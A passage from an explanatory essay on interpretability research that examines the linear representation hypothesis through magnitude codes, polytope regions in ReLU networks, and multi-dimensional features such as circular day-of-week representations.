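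A shortage of space probably explains the result. The researchers calculate that giving each combination of token and position its own direction would take 300 directions, whereas the magnitude code needs only 30. The largest networks had room for separate subspaces and used them. The magnitude intervention also worked in those networks, perhaps because its adjustable scales could imitate how they store each position. Its success in a large network is therefore not evidence against linear subspaces.

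This code is a counterexample to the claim that every network stores every feature along its own direction. It only suits items that the network will need in order or in reverse, because each item hides those stored at smaller scales. Language models also represent many features in limited space, but the study did not test transformers, so it doesn't show how often large language models use a similar code.

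### When scaling crosses a boundary

Size can also matter because of how later layers respond to an activation. As long as every unit in a ReLU network stays on the same side of its threshold, the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. N units have at most 2ᴺ on/off patterns. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the inputs that share a pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides, such as a cube.

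Take an activation along one direction with size t, and suppose that the scores for two classes are:

X = t
Y = 3·ReLU(t − 1)

At t = 1, X is 1 and Y is 0, so the network chooses X. At t = 2, X is 2 and Y is 3, so it chooses Y, even though the direction is the same. Scaling the direction past t = 1 crosses the boundary between the two regions and changes its effect, and the choice switches to Y at t = 1.5.

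*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* describes an image classifier that changed its answer to cheetah when researchers scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a picture of a cougar. The researchers proposed using regions of neighbouring polytopes, instead of directions alone, as the units of explanation, and tested three predictions.

One proposal is that a direction with several meanings passes through regions that each have a single meaning. In an image model and GPT-2, most clusters of nearby activations had a single meaning, and clusters based only on which units were active were often interpretable too. However, many directions found by a standard factorisation method also kept one meaning across all the regions they crossed, so such regions do not rule out directions that have the same meaning throughout a layer.

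The second prediction was that boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. To measure density, the researchers counted the units that switched on or off between two images and divided that count by the distance between the images' activations. The difference was small but statistically significant, grew towards the output, and did not appear in an untrained network.

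The evidence only partly supported the third prediction. If boundaries mark where a direction stops having its usual meaning, they should be dense where scaling changes the predicted class. The researchers found a dense shell of boundaries when they scaled activations down towards zero, but when they scaled activations up, the class often changed where boundaries were sparse. The two-class example shows one way this can happen. Past the boundary, Y equals 3t − 3, and because the constant −3 does not grow with t, Y overtakes X inside a single region. Counting boundaries therefore isn't enough to find where a direction's effect changes.

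A good sparse dictionary would not remove the problem. In a forum version of the same work, Black, Sharkey and colleagues point out that each combination of active features has its own pattern of interference, which can push different units over their thresholds. Unless interference is negligible, someone who knows all the features may still have to run the network to find out what a particular combination does.

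An activation can be an exact sum of features even when the next layer responds differently in each region. The polytope view therefore limits what we can predict about later layers from a direction more than it limits what a direction can represent. The view is also exact only for activation functions made of straight pieces. Many language models use SiLU or GELU instead, which make the boundaries between regions gradual. Gupta and colleagues found a similar effect in a model with SiLU, with low-sensitivity regions around the days of the week and rapid changes between those regions.

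### Linearity as addition and scaling

Some defenders of the hypothesis accept multi-dimensional features. In *What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?* (Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, 2024), Olah argues that a representation is linear if features combine by addition and if scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity. Neither condition requires a feature to have only one dimension. Csordás and colleagues quote his view that if representations were not linear even in this sense, it would be "back to the drawing board" for many questions about how to interpret weights.

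Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this wider sense, because each lies in a small linear subspace. They propose that an activation vector is a sum

h = V₁·f₁ + V₂·f₂ + …

where each fᵢ is now a short list of numbers and each Vᵢ is a matrix with one column per number. For the day of the week, f is (cos θ, sin θ) and V has two columns. The original hypothesis is the special case in which every list has one entry.

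The reply works well for the days of the week. Context adds roughly the same vector to all seven days, and a less definite day is scaled down towards the centre. The reply also covers the counting curve if the curve's position adds to the model's other features. But moving along the curve changes the count without changing its intensity, so scaling has to mean changing something like how strongly the model represents that count.

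The wider definition does not cover the magnitude code, in which items add but multiplying a token's vector by 0.4 changes its position in the sequence, not its intensity. Csordás and colleagues chose this example to challenge that definition. The definition also only partly answers the polytope view, because a layer can satisfy both the addition and scaling conditions and still feed later layers that respond differently at different scales.

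The wider definition also makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy. If a feature could have any number of dimensions, every activation pattern in a layer with 4,096 units would count as one 4,096-dimensional feature. In the discussion of *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith warned that a vaguer definition of "feature" could protect the hypothesis from counterexamples. This is like adding an interaction feature for every combination of variables. Engels and colleagues limit the problem by requiring features to be irreducible and to have few dimensions, although their scores measure irreducibility only as a matter of degree.

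It is unclear how many features need more than one direction. Apart from days, months and years, Engels and colleagues found few multi-dimensional features that they could interpret. They could not tell whether such features are rare, whether their search missed them, or whether most of them have more than two dimensions and so were not detected by tests designed for two-dimensional features.
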